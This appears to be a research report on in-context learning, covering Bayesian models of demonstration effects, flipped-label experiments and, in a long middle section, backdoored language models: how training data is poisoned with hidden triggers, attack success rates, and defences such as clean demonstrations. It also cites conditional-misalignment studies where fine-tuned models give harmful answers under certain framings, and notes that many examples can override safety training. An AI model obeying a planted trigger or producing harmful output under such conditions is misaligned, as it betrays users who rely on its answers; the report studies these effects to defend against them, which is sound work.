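To see which terms fine-tuning changes, Arora and colleagues trained small networks, with up to 16 layers and 114 million weights, from scratch on synthetic data. The data came from five random processes, each producing strings of symbols with its own statistical pattern. A demonstration was a short string from one of these processes. The priors estimated with the formula were roughly equal, as expected, because all five processes appeared equally often in pretraining. K was generally higher for longer strings, which reveal more about the process.

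They then fine-tuned the networks on strings from only one process. A little fine-tuning strongly shifted the prior towards that process but hardly changed the per-example probabilities of the other four. More fine-tuning also reduced those probabilities, so demonstrations could no longer fully restore the original behaviour. The shift in the prior was abrupt and took more fine-tuning in larger networks. The per-example probabilities began to fall after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size, which suggests that larger networks had a shorter stage in which only the prior had changed.

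The type of fine-tuning also mattered. Arora and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make one more likely than the other. It lowered the per-example probabilities for all five processes, including the one it was meant to promote.

These results suggest that demonstrations can correct a shortcut more fully when the fine-tuning that caused it was light. But the networks were tiny, and the fine-tuning changed which process they expected, not which feature of a text they relied on. The estimates also became less reliable as fine-tuning increased. For the eight-layer network, the formula's typical error rose from 2.8% of the average probability after the lightest fine-tuning in the appendix to 11.2% after the heaviest.

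Arora and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a real model. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and argue that the tuning changed its priors but not its knowledge of the tasks. Judging by the estimates in their appendix, though, all three terms can change together. On CREAK, a set of true-or-false statements that test common sense, P₊ rises from 0.53 in the original model to 0.89 in the tuned one, while K falls from 0.40 to 0.22.

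### When each new example adds less

The basic formula gives the tenth disagreement as much weight as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first released in November 2025, instead have the evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations:

log posterior odds = b + γn^(1−α).

Here b is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. The form follows from an earlier observation that the benefit of each additional example shrinks as a power of its position in the prompt. If the nth example adds A/n^α, the first n together add about γn^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues took this power law from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which describes in-context learning as a weighted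 average of two strategies, one that recalls training tasks and one that generalises to new ones.

Converting log odds to a probability produces an S-curve. The model's behaviour barely changes at first, then turns suddenly and levels off. The turn comes when the evidence cancels the prior, at

n* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula by asking models whether they would make various statements, after showing them up to 128 example answers from a persona the model didn't normally adopt. The prior came from pretraining and instruction tuning, not from a planted shortcut. The researchers also varied the prior directly by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations and, in their account, shifts b by a constant amount. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for Llama 3.1 8B had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's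 behaviour on held-out data. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.97 for two other models of similar size, and 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, though the 70B model needed only a few demonstrations to adopt a persona.

The 0.98 comes from a relatively easy test of whether the formula can predict how many examples a model needs. For each persona, the researchers measured 25 numbers of demonstrations at 29 steering strengths and held out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time, so the formula had already been fitted to every number of demonstrations, usually at slightly weaker and slightly stronger steering. Predicting the effect of 64 demonstrations from the effects of four and eight would be much harder. Each data point was an average over 100 random prompts, so the curve describes typical behaviour, and individual prompts may differ from it.

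A test with flipped labels is closer to the problem of a learned rule. The model had to classify sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the demonstrations rotated the three labels, so that each had a different meaning than usual. The correlation on held-out data was 0.96. The model needed substantially more demonstrations than it had for the personas, which is expected when the prior is the ordinary meaning of a word.

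(Both groups also found that enough examples can override some effects of safety training.)

The worked example changes if the evidence grows as the square root of the number of demonstrations (α = 0.5), with the prior still at 1,000 to 1 and the first disagreement still at 9 to 1. If the rules disagree on every demonstration, it now takes 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 demonstrations to provide as much evidence as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 did before. Nine demonstrations are just too few to outweigh the prior, and ten are enough.

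The discount affects a feature-balanced set more because, in the derivation by Bigelow and colleagues, it depends on the total number of demonstrations, including those that fit both rules. With n demonstrations, half of them disagreements, the log evidence is ½ × log 9 × √n, and the model needs forty demonstrations. The table shows the results for other priors, with the sizes of feature-balanced sets rounded up to an even number.

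| Prior odds for the length rule | Full evidence, all disagree | Full evidence, feature-balanced | Square-root growth, all disagree | Square-root growth, feature-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 to 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 7 | 14 | 40 | 160 |

The square root is only an illustration, since α varies with the model and the task, and Bigelow and colleagues didn't test mixed sets. But if the evidence grows about this slowly, a strong bias could require far more demonstrations than the basic formula implies, and balancing the features would take about four times as many examples instead of twice as many. Balancing is still worthwhile if the alternative is a set that can't rule out the reversed rule.

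With square-root growth, sixteen feature-balanced demonstrations favour the true rule by only 81 to 1. In Schoch and Ji's experiment, random sets of sixteen demonstrations largely offset the planted bias, so either their models had a weaker prior than the one in the example or the evidence was stronger. Results for only one number of demonstrations can't show which. Zero-shot answers give an estimate of b, and measurements with several larger numbers of demonstrations would give γ and α.

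### How far to trust the arithmetic

Other curves fit about as well as the Bayesian formula, so a good fit doesn't show that a model is doing anything like Bayesian updating. Arora and colleagues compared their formula with two power laws and a logistic curve. When they fitted all four to complete results from the pretrained synthetic networks, the typical errors were between 2.7% and 2.8%. On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the average errors were between 16.0% and 16.8%, and the logistic curve did slightly better than the Bayesian formula. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

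The Bayesian formula was better at predicting from very little data. Fitted to the first 5% of each synthetic curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the best alternative. This is the more useful test for someone who wants to try a few demonstrations and estimate how many more they need. But with the first 10% of the curve, the Bayesian formula was best only for the two smallest networks, and the simple power law was better for the three larger ones.

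The derivation also assumes that all the demonstrations are identical, which simplifies the algebra but is never true in practice. A feature-balanced set violates this assumption by design, since only half its examples are evidence against the length rule. Near-duplicates are a separate problem, because the sum counts ten versions of the same sentence pair as ten pieces of evidence even though they give the model little more information than one.

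Order is a further difficulty. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, but a corrective demonstration described earlier in this report worked only when it came last. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a related requirement. If a Bayesian learner generates data from its own predictions and then reads that data, its predictions shouldn't change on average, because it has learned nothing new. Falck and colleagues found that Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some settings, particularly over long runs of generated data, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

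*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports a milder result, that models shown the outcomes of biased coin flips started with poor priors but then updated them broadly as Bayes' theorem requires. Most of the error came from the priors. The two findings are compatible if one treats the formula as an approximation to how behaviour changes on average, which is enough to estimate how many examples are needed.

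It is less clear what the "rules" correspond to inside a model. The worked example lists two or three rules with a number for each, but a real model has only weights and activations. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, looked for something like competing rules in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it long sequences of words produced by random walks over a hidden layout, either a four-by-four grid or a ring, and mixed the two in different proportions. When the mixture was even, the model's activations contained both layouts at once, along separate directions. When they copied activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, the model became more likely to predict steps that were possible only on the grid, including some that had not appeared in the ring prompt.

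This suggests that the model represented the layouts as wholes and wasn't just copying pairs of neighbouring words. But the effect on unseen steps appeared only in later layers, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues think that the model also copies, so they conclude that neither explanation is enough by itself. To the extent that a model copies, its answer depends on which demonstrations most resemble the question, and counting the disagreements doesn't measure that resemblance.

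Most of these experiments measured answers that models gave immediately, but many current models reason at length first. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) studied this difference in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, using a prior stated in the prompt. Models had to predict numbers from a linear formula, given a description of roughly what the formula was, how precise that information was and how likely it was to be relevant. The researchers measured a description's value as the number of extra demonstrations that would improve predictions by the same amount. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, one very precise description was worth about 106 demonstrations if it was certain to be relevant, but only 4.7 if there was a 10% chance that it described another task.

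Without reasoning, every language model that Nguyen and colleagues tested made far too little use of the most precise descriptions. With reasoning, most came close to the ideal predictor, and the three tested with unreliable descriptions relied less on a description when the demonstrations contradicted it. Reasoning might also help a fine-tuned model give full weight to examples that contradict its bias. But the prompt in these experiments stated how far to trust the prior, and a model with a length bias isn't given that information.

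## Clean examples given to models trained to obey a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare word, to some of the training examples and gives them all the same label, whatever they mean. The fine-tuned model then gives that label whenever the trigger appears. It does its task normally on ordinary texts, which lack the trigger, whereas a rule based on text length affects every answer.

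He and colleagues compare backdoors to the accidental patterns in real datasets, such as the tie between negation words and the label "contradiction". Planted patterns can be much stronger, as measured by the researchers' z-score. SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, has 67,349 training examples. If an attacker puts one trigger into 10% of them and labels them all negative, and the expected share of negatives is one half, z is about 82, compared with 8 for long inputs in the invented dataset at the start of this report. He and colleagues discarded training examples containing words with extreme scores, which caught at least 98.8% of the poisoned examples in eleven of twelve tests.

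That defence requires access to the training data. Someone who uses a model over the internet controls only the prompt. They also can't measure the bias, because a test item becomes a prior-conflicting example only when someone adds the trigger to it.

### A defence for people who can't change the model

Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, tested whether correctly labelled demonstrations weaken a trigger the user doesn't know about. Their revised version, published in April 2025, adds tests on Llama 3.

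For the main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on datasets in which 10% of the examples carried a trigger and the attacker's label. The four triggers were a rare, meaningless word, a fixed sentence, a rewriting in Biblical style, and a rewriting with an unusual grammatical structure (the syntactic trigger). The models classified SST-2 reviews as positive or negative, tweets by emotion (four classes), and TREC questions by type (six classes).

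Each prompt contained five demonstrations per label, or ten for the reviews, twenty for the tweets and thirty for the questions. Mo and colleagues either drew them randomly from clean data, picked those closest in meaning to the test input, or used examples with written reasons for their labels. To get these reasons, they had ChatGPT explain fifteen examples per label, then sampled randomly from those.

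They report two measures. Attack success rate is how often the model gives the attacker's label to inputs with the trigger, counting only inputs for which that label is wrong. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The table shows attack success rates in percent, including those for two existing defences that alter the input instead of adding demonstrations. Back-translation translates the input into Chinese and back, and ONION uses a small language model to find and delete words that seem out of place.

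| Dataset and trigger | No defence | Random examples | Examples with reasons | Back-translation | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare word | 99.1 | 17.3 | 10.3 | 29.0 | 40.7 |
| SST-2, sentence | 99.0 | 60.0 | 52.9 | 50.0 | 94.2 |
| SST-2, style | 69.1 | 38.5 | 27.6 | 31.4 | 72.0 |
| SST-2, syntactic | 100.0 | 55.0 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 96.3 |
| Tweets, rare word | 30.6 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 22.9 | 42.8 |
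| Tweets, sentence | 40.2 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 11.7 | 59.3 |
| Tweets, style | 75.7 | 27.4 | 23.3 | 63.6 | 80.4 |
| Tweets, syntactic | 90.9 | 23.8 | 23.1 | 35.1 | 80.9 |
| TREC, rare word | 99.2 | 39.5 | 12.0 | 48.3 | 7.7 |
| TREC, sentence | 100.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| TREC, style | 52.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 50.9 |
| TREC, syntactic | 100.0 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 98.0 |

Demonstrations lowered the attack success rate in every case, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the dataset. On TREC, three of the four triggers almost stopped working. On SST-2, the attack success rate with random examples was still 60.0% for the sentence trigger and 55.0% for the syntactic trigger. Because SST-2 has only two labels, these rates are also the model's error rates on the attacked inputs, so it still did worse than random guessing.

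The better results on TREC came with lower accuracy on clean questions. For the model with the syntactic trigger, clean accuracy fell from 97.2% to 88.6%, whether or not the examples included reasons, so the model made four times as many errors on ordinary questions. The examples with reasons cut attack success by 99.8 points. Even if every answer that the attack no longer changed were correct, total accuracy would improve only if at least about 8% of incoming questions carried the trigger. The defence may still be worthwhile if the errors an attacker causes do much more harm than ordinary ones. On SST-2, clean accuracy hardly changed.

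The examples with reasons did better than back-translation in ten of the twelve cases. Random examples did better than it in nine, but did worse on three of the four SST-2 triggers. Back-translation also did less harm to accuracy on clean TREC questions, which stayed at or above 96.4%. ONION had the lowest attack success rate for the rare word on TREC, but it reduced clean accuracy there to 71.8%. In four other cases it made the attack more successful, perhaps because it deleted words the model needed. Back-translation isn't reliable everywhere either. In *ICLShield* (2025), which studies backdoors planted through the prompt, it lowered attack success by only about three points on average.

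### What the written reasons add

Demonstrations with reasons gave the lowest attack success rate of the three kinds in ten cases and tied for the lowest in another. Mo and colleagues attribute this to the example of correct reasoning. But in the sample prompt they print, each response names the label first ("This sentence is considered Negative because...") and then explains it, so a model that copies this format gives its label before it writes any reasoning. The reasons might still help by showing what the labels depend on, or just by making the expected answer look different from the one-word answers in the fine-tuning data.

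Correct reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 a demonstration that works through a question step by step. A model could then reason correctly about a new question and still end with the attacker's answer, an inconsistency they used to detect attacks. But the attacker had planted the backdoor in the prompt, so the weights didn't need correcting.

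Similar examples, surprisingly, did worse than random ones in eight of the twelve cases. Mo and colleagues tried four other ways of finding similar examples on SST-2, and none beat random selection on any trigger. (For one of the four, three of the printed rates are identical to those with no defence, which looks like a copying error.)

### Correction without contradiction

It is puzzling that these demonstrations work. The model has learned something like "judge the sentiment, but answer negative if the trigger is present". A demonstration without the trigger has the same label with or without the exception in this rule, so by the prior-and-evidence formula no number of them should help.

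Some demonstrations might contain a trigger by accident, since Mo and colleagues define clean data only by whether its labels are correct. A few film reviews will happen to have the unusual grammatical structure. But a meaningless rare word hardly ever occurs in a real review, and that was the trigger that random examples weakened most on SST-2.

Demonstrations may weaken the trigger by making the task clearer, so that the meaning of the text has more influence on the model's answer, but two results give some reason to doubt this explanation. An appendix to the study reports that Llama 2, before any fine-tuning, classified 59.4% of the TREC questions correctly with no demonstrations and 59.0% with thirty. The demonstrations apparently did little to clarify the task, yet most of the triggers weakened more on TREC than on any other dataset. Similar examples also performed poorly, although they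 should clarify the task at least as well as random ones.

A test on Llama 3 8B gave a similar result. Mo and colleagues put demonstrations from 28 other tasks, such as general-knowledge questions, before SST-2 reviews. Attack success for the style trigger fell from 98.7% to 10.9%, compared with 32.0% when the demonstrations were film reviews. The unrelated demonstrations also worked better against the sentence trigger, but worse against the syntactic trigger and the rare-word trigger (75.6% attack success, compared with 57.4% for film reviews). They also reduced the rare-word model's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 71.7%, so some of these prompts may simply have confused the model.

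A second possibility is that the trigger rule depends on the prompt resembling the fine-tuning data, where each input stood alone. This possibility also came up for the length bias. The same appendix shows that the models' skill at the task partly depended on that setting. The next table gives clean accuracy on TREC for Llama 2 models poisoned with the rare word.

| Fine-tuning data | No demonstrations | Six demonstrations | Thirty demonstrations |
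|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs alone | 97.2% | 93.4% | 90.0% |
| Inputs preceded by demonstrations | 82.6% | 97.2% | 97.8% |

Each model did best with prompts like those it was trained on. If the trigger rule also depends on the prompt resembling the training prompts, adding demonstrations would weaken the rule without contradicting it. But the rule would have to depend on this resemblance much more than task performance does. With thirty demonstrations, attack success for the model in the first row fell from 99.2% to 39.5%, but the model still scored 31 points higher than the original Llama 2, so it had kept most of what fine-tuning had taught it.

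If demonstrations work only because they are unfamiliar, a trigger should still work on a model that saw demonstrations throughout fine-tuning. The model in the second row was fine-tuned this way, and its attack success rate could have settled the question, but Mo and colleagues report only its clean accuracy.

Mo and colleagues report another experiment that fits the second explanation well. Instead of adding demonstrations, they made Llama 3 describe or translate the review before classifying it. For the rare-word trigger, describing the review reduced attack success from 99.7% to 9.7%, and translating it reduced attack success to 25.3%, compared with 57.4% for random demonstrations. A translation adds no information about sentiment, but it does separate the label from the question. Mo and colleagues instead suggest that the attacker's label would conflict with the text the model has just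 written, and that models tend to stay coherent.

Research on other fine-tuned behaviours supports a link between the behaviour and the training context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for educational purposes. The model seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave harmful answers when the prompt had a similar educational framing. The pattern was less clear in GPT-4o.

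Resemblance to the training prompt may depend more on the model's internal activations than on wording. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on bad advice, always with a prompt that told the model to be malicious. The 7B models gave harmful answers 48.1% of the time with that prompt and 1.2% of the time without it. Other prompts led to rates in between, and the rate was higher when a prompt produced activations closer to those from training. The similarity of activations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of harmful answers, compared with 0.67 for the similarity of wording.

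These results are correlational and don't involve trigger words, but the same method could test the second explanation directly. Researchers could measure whether demonstrations move a backdoored model's activations away from its activations on the training data, and whether larger shifts coincide with larger drops in attack success.

### Whether demonstrations dilute the trigger

The third explanation is that demonstrations dilute attention to the trigger. A language model uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens. Suppose a head weights the trigger 150 times as heavily as any other token. In a prompt of 30 tokens, the trigger gets 150/179, or 84%, of that head's attention. If demonstrations extend the prompt to 600 tokens, the share falls to 150/749, or 20%. But if the head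 weights the trigger 3,000 times as heavily, the share falls only from 99% to 83%. Dilution could therefore matter a great deal for some triggers and very little for others.

Evidence suggests that triggers work through attention. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored BERT models, a small share of attention heads focused far more on the trigger than on other words. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced a trigger that made an 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French. Attention heads in early layers combined the trigger's tokens at the last position of the input, and the signal passed through the later layers from there.

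Interfering with attention also weakens triggers. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), forcing one attention head in a critical layer of Qwen2.5-7B to attend to all tokens equally cut attack success by 38 to 60%. In *DETAM* (2025), changing the attention of a poisoned Llama 2 model reduced attack success from 100% to 8%.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that irrelevant text drew attention away from the question and weakened the model's support for the correct answer. Diluting attention this way would help against a backdoor only if the trigger lost more influence than the rest of the input.

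Mo and colleagues' experiments on the number and order of demonstrations help a little to distinguish the three explanations. Attack success fell further as the number of examples per label rose from one to five, but all three explanations predict this. On the tweets, shuffled demonstrations generally worked better than demonstrations grouped by label, which dilution alone doesn't predict because the amount of text was the same. Mo and colleagues attribute the difference to recency bias, a tendency to favour labels that appear near the end of the prompt. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from a general shift in which labels the model prefers, rather than a change in how it treats the trigger.

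The experiments don't isolate any of the three explanations, and more than one may be right. An easy test of the dilution explanation would be to place meaningless text of the same length before the question.

### Triggers that survive demonstrations

The clearest negative result predates Mo and colleagues' study. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues planted backdoors in models with 1.3 to 6 billion weights and tested them on prompts that contained four clean demonstrations. For the 6-billion-weight model, the attack success rate was about 100% on both film reviews and question types, and 81% and 59% on two other tasks. For film reviews, the rate also stayed above 90% with each of twelve prompt formats that the model hadn't seen in training.

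Kandpal and colleagues used fewer demonstrations than Mo and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference. They also designed their training method to make the backdoor carry over to new prompts. With more ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor worked on the original prompt format but often failed on others. This fits the second explanation, and it means a defender can't count on unfamiliar prompts to disable a trigger, because an attacker can prepare for them.

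Prompts with higher accuracy on clean inputs also tended to have higher attack success, which suggests that a clearer task isn't enough to weaken a backdoor. A user who picks the prompt that performs best on clean inputs may therefore pick one that makes the backdoor especially effective.

Demonstrations that contradicted the trigger rule did reduce attack success. Kandpal and colleagues inserted the trigger into the demonstrations but kept the correct labels, and attack success fell further as more of the four examples contained the trigger. The effect was weaker in larger models. Building these demonstrations, like building the feature-balanced sets for length, requires knowing what the shortcut is.

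*Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to contradict a backdoor without knowing the trigger. For each question, a second language model writes evidence against the backdoored model's reasons for its answer, and the prompt includes that evidence. Combined with a change to the weights, this reduced attack success by up to 98%.

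Clean demonstrations can weaken a backdoor even in a large model. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which shares several researchers with Mo and colleagues' study, used a poisoned instruction as the trigger for Llama 2 70B. Two clean demonstrations per label reduced attack success from 96.5% to 48.6% on SST-2, from 83.3% to 64.3% on hate speech and from 84.4% to 33.6% on tweets. The version trained on human feedback was harder to poison, and demonstrations reduced its rates to 42.2%, 28.5% and 10.4%. These reductions are large, but a trigger that works a third or half of the time is still useful to an attacker.

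Results on Llama 3 8B were similar. With random film-review demonstrations, the four text triggers still had success rates between 32.0% and 69.4%, but an instruction trigger's rate fell from 100% to 3.2%. Asking the model to check its own first answer worked better than demonstrations for every trigger except style, with success rates between 1.2% and 38.4%. It reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

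Demonstrations helped least against a backdoor that affected free text instead of labels. Mo and colleagues took a Llama 2 model poisoned to write negatively about Joe Biden and showed it neutral answers about a contrasting figure. With five random demonstrations, its share of negative responses fell from 48.6% to 38.2%, still far above a clean model's 1.1%. For a similar backdoor about OpenAI, the share fell from 80.7% to 55.3%, while a clean model's was 5.9%.

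Later open models remain easy to poison. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) reports attack success rates of 74 to 100% on undefended versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Demonstrations from an untrusted source can add to the problem. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes ICLScan, a detection method that relies on the finding that backdoored models readily learn a second trigger from the prompt even when only a small minority of the demonstrations contain it, whereas clean models tend to follow the majority.

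## Examples whose labels are flipped or all the same

Clean demonstrations weakened many backdoors without contradicting them, so those experiments show little about how much the labels in a prompt affect the model's answer. Two harsher tests change the labels. The first gives every demonstration the wrong label to see whether the model stops using the ordinary meaning of words such as "positive". These flipped labels often have too little influence on the answer. The second gives every demonstration the same label, which can influence the answer so much that the model ignores the question.

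### Reading a flipped-label score

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews in which every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". A model that then labels a new favourable review "negative" has followed the demonstrations, while one that answers "positive" has kept to the word's usual meaning. Some researchers score answers against the usual labels and others against the flipped ones, so a low score can mean opposite things in different papers. The table shows both scores for an imaginary model that gets 90% of reviews right with ordinary demonstrations.

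| How the model answers | Accuracy against usual labels | Accuracy against flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the flip | 90% | 10% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the flip on half of the reviews | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the flip on every review | 10% | 90% |

A score near 50% shows that the demonstrations had an effect, but the model could either be unsure about every review or have reversed half of its answers. The probabilities it gives to each label help distinguish these two cases.

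### Model size and instruction tuning

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran this test on six two-label tasks in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023). They gave the models sixteen demonstrations per label, flipped the labels on a growing share of them, and scored the answers against the usual labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with no flipped labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Reversing all its answers would have given 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models fell to about the level of guessing but no further, so the demonstrations had cancelled the labels' usual meaning without replacing it. The researchers concluded that only large models can override what they learned about labels in pretraining.

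Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, made the models less likely to follow flipped labels. Accuracy fell to 31% for Google's PaLM models but never fell below chance for their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models were better, though, at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", where the smallest beat its untuned counterpart by 9.6 points. Instruction tuning apparently improved the models' ability to learn from examples, but it strengthened their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more.

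*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical reason for the effect of size. It analyses a network with a single attention layer that learns linear relationships from demonstrations, and measures the network's size by the number of input directions it can use. The best small network uses only the directions in which the inputs vary most. A larger one also uses less important directions and picks up any noise in them, so wrong labels disturb it more. This fits the experiments, but the theory concerns random noise in a toy network, whereas a consistent flip is a pattern a model could learn.

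Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the claim that small models don't respond to flipped labels. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the prompt, and scored the answers against the flipped labels. Accuracy rose well above guessing, but the models stayed less certain of their answers than they were with normal labels, and this gap levelled off instead of closing as the prompt filled up.

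The gap varied widely. For Llama 2 70B, flipping the labels raised the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels, by 0.17 on film reviews and 1.00 on news topics. Assuming natural logarithms, entropy would rise by 0.17 if a model choosing between two labels went from 95% sure to 88% sure. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference once there were enough demonstrations.

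In the formula from Arora and colleagues, a strong prior only increases the number of demonstrations a model needs. A gap that never closes suggests that the model is also worse at the reversed task, or that each further demonstration adds very little.

### Training a model to take labels from the prompt

Some fine-tuning makes models follow demonstrations more closely. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned instruction-tuned PaLM models on prompts from 22 datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters, so the models had to infer the task from the demonstrations.

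They then tested the models on flipped labels, with four demonstrations per label. The test labels were flipped too, so a high score means that the model followed the flipped demonstrations. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below random guessing. Symbol tuning raised the score by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion weights, 33.7 for the one with 62 billion and 34.0 for the one with 540 billion, even though the training data contained no flipped labels. The tuned models scored at least as high as the original PaLM models, but their average was still not significantly better than guessing.

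On ordinary tasks, where the prompt included instructions and meaningful labels, symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 63.9% to 57.6% but raised the largest model's from 82.2% to 84.4%. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that a small model may overfit and lose some of its earlier knowledge. Symbol tuning also changes the model's weights, so someone who controls only the prompt can't use it.

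### Flipped labels on newer models

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports less clear-cut results on small open models than its full title, which states that small models cannot flip their labels. The study tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight demonstrations. The table shows some of the results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. For tasks with more than two labels, flipping replaced each label with another.

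| Task | No demonstrations | Eight normal | Eight flipped | Answers that followed the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| Inference (MNLI, three labels) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

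Krishna Kumar's main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. The other figures show a model partway through a change. On sentiment tasks, one flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, and nothing suggests that the decline had stopped. The prompt also kept its instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, which supports the labels' usual meanings. Eight demonstrations may be too few to override those meanings. Bigelow and colleagues also found, in the test with rotated labels described earlier, that a model needed far more demonstrations to adopt new label meanings than to adopt a persona.

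On the duplicate-question task, demonstrations with flipped labels oddly raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%, almost as much as correct ones did. Demonstrations evidently teach more than which label goes with which input, and on this task most of the benefit came from something else, such as the format or the kind of question.

Smaller models can also follow flipped labels on some tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights, learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a passage. Transformers gained the most from additional examples.

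With much longer prompts, current models follow altered labels closely. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, between 120 and 328 labelled peptides (short chains of amino acids). The models then predicted properties such as whether a new peptide would assemble into larger structures. Their average macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and weights all labels equally, was 0.63 with correct labels, 0.41 with no examples and 0.20 when every label was wrong. Wrong labels lowered scores more than missing labels did in 22 of 25 combinations of model and task.

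On self-assembly, GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 0.857 to 0.164. Reversing all its usual answers would have given about 0.12, so the model followed the altered labels almost completely. The test was fairly easy to pass, though, because the models probably had weaker priors about peptides than about the word "positive", and the prompt included an instruction to prefer patterns that the examples supported. The result still suggests that a few hundred examples can strongly influence a current model when its prior is modest.

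### Why a shortcut is easier to correct

Examples that correct a shortcut use labels with their usual meaning. If a fine-tuned model has learned to label long inputs False, a long example correctly labelled True contradicts that rule but agrees with what the model learned about truth and falsehood in pretraining. A flipped label contradicts both the word's meaning and the model's earlier training on the task.

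The difference also means that partial success can be more useful against a planted shortcut. When demonstrations weaken a length rule, the model can fall back on its ability to judge meaning, which may be intact. It has no such fallback when they weaken the usual meaning of "positive", so it guesses until it has adopted the reversed meaning. The GPT-3 models only reached the guessing stage, but weakening a planted shortcut to a similar degree might have achieved most of the correction.

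Kossen and colleagues also replaced the labels with "A" and "B", which have no prior connection to sentiment. The models learned these more slowly than the normal labels but faster than the flipped ones, and learned "A means negative" as easily as "A means positive". This is some evidence that the words' usual meaning accounted for at least part of the difficulty of learning flipped labels.

A model that fails the flipped-label test may therefore still respond well to balanced demonstrations against a shortcut. Every example in a flipped set contradicts the prior, but only half of those in a feature-balanced set do, so a model that passes the test may still need more examples to drop a stubborn shortcut.

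### When every demonstration has the same label

Labels can also have far too much influence. In *In-Context Fixation* (May 2026), the main task was to decide whether a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right. With balanced labels, they got between 51% and 86%. The same happened in tasks about sentiment, temperature and size.

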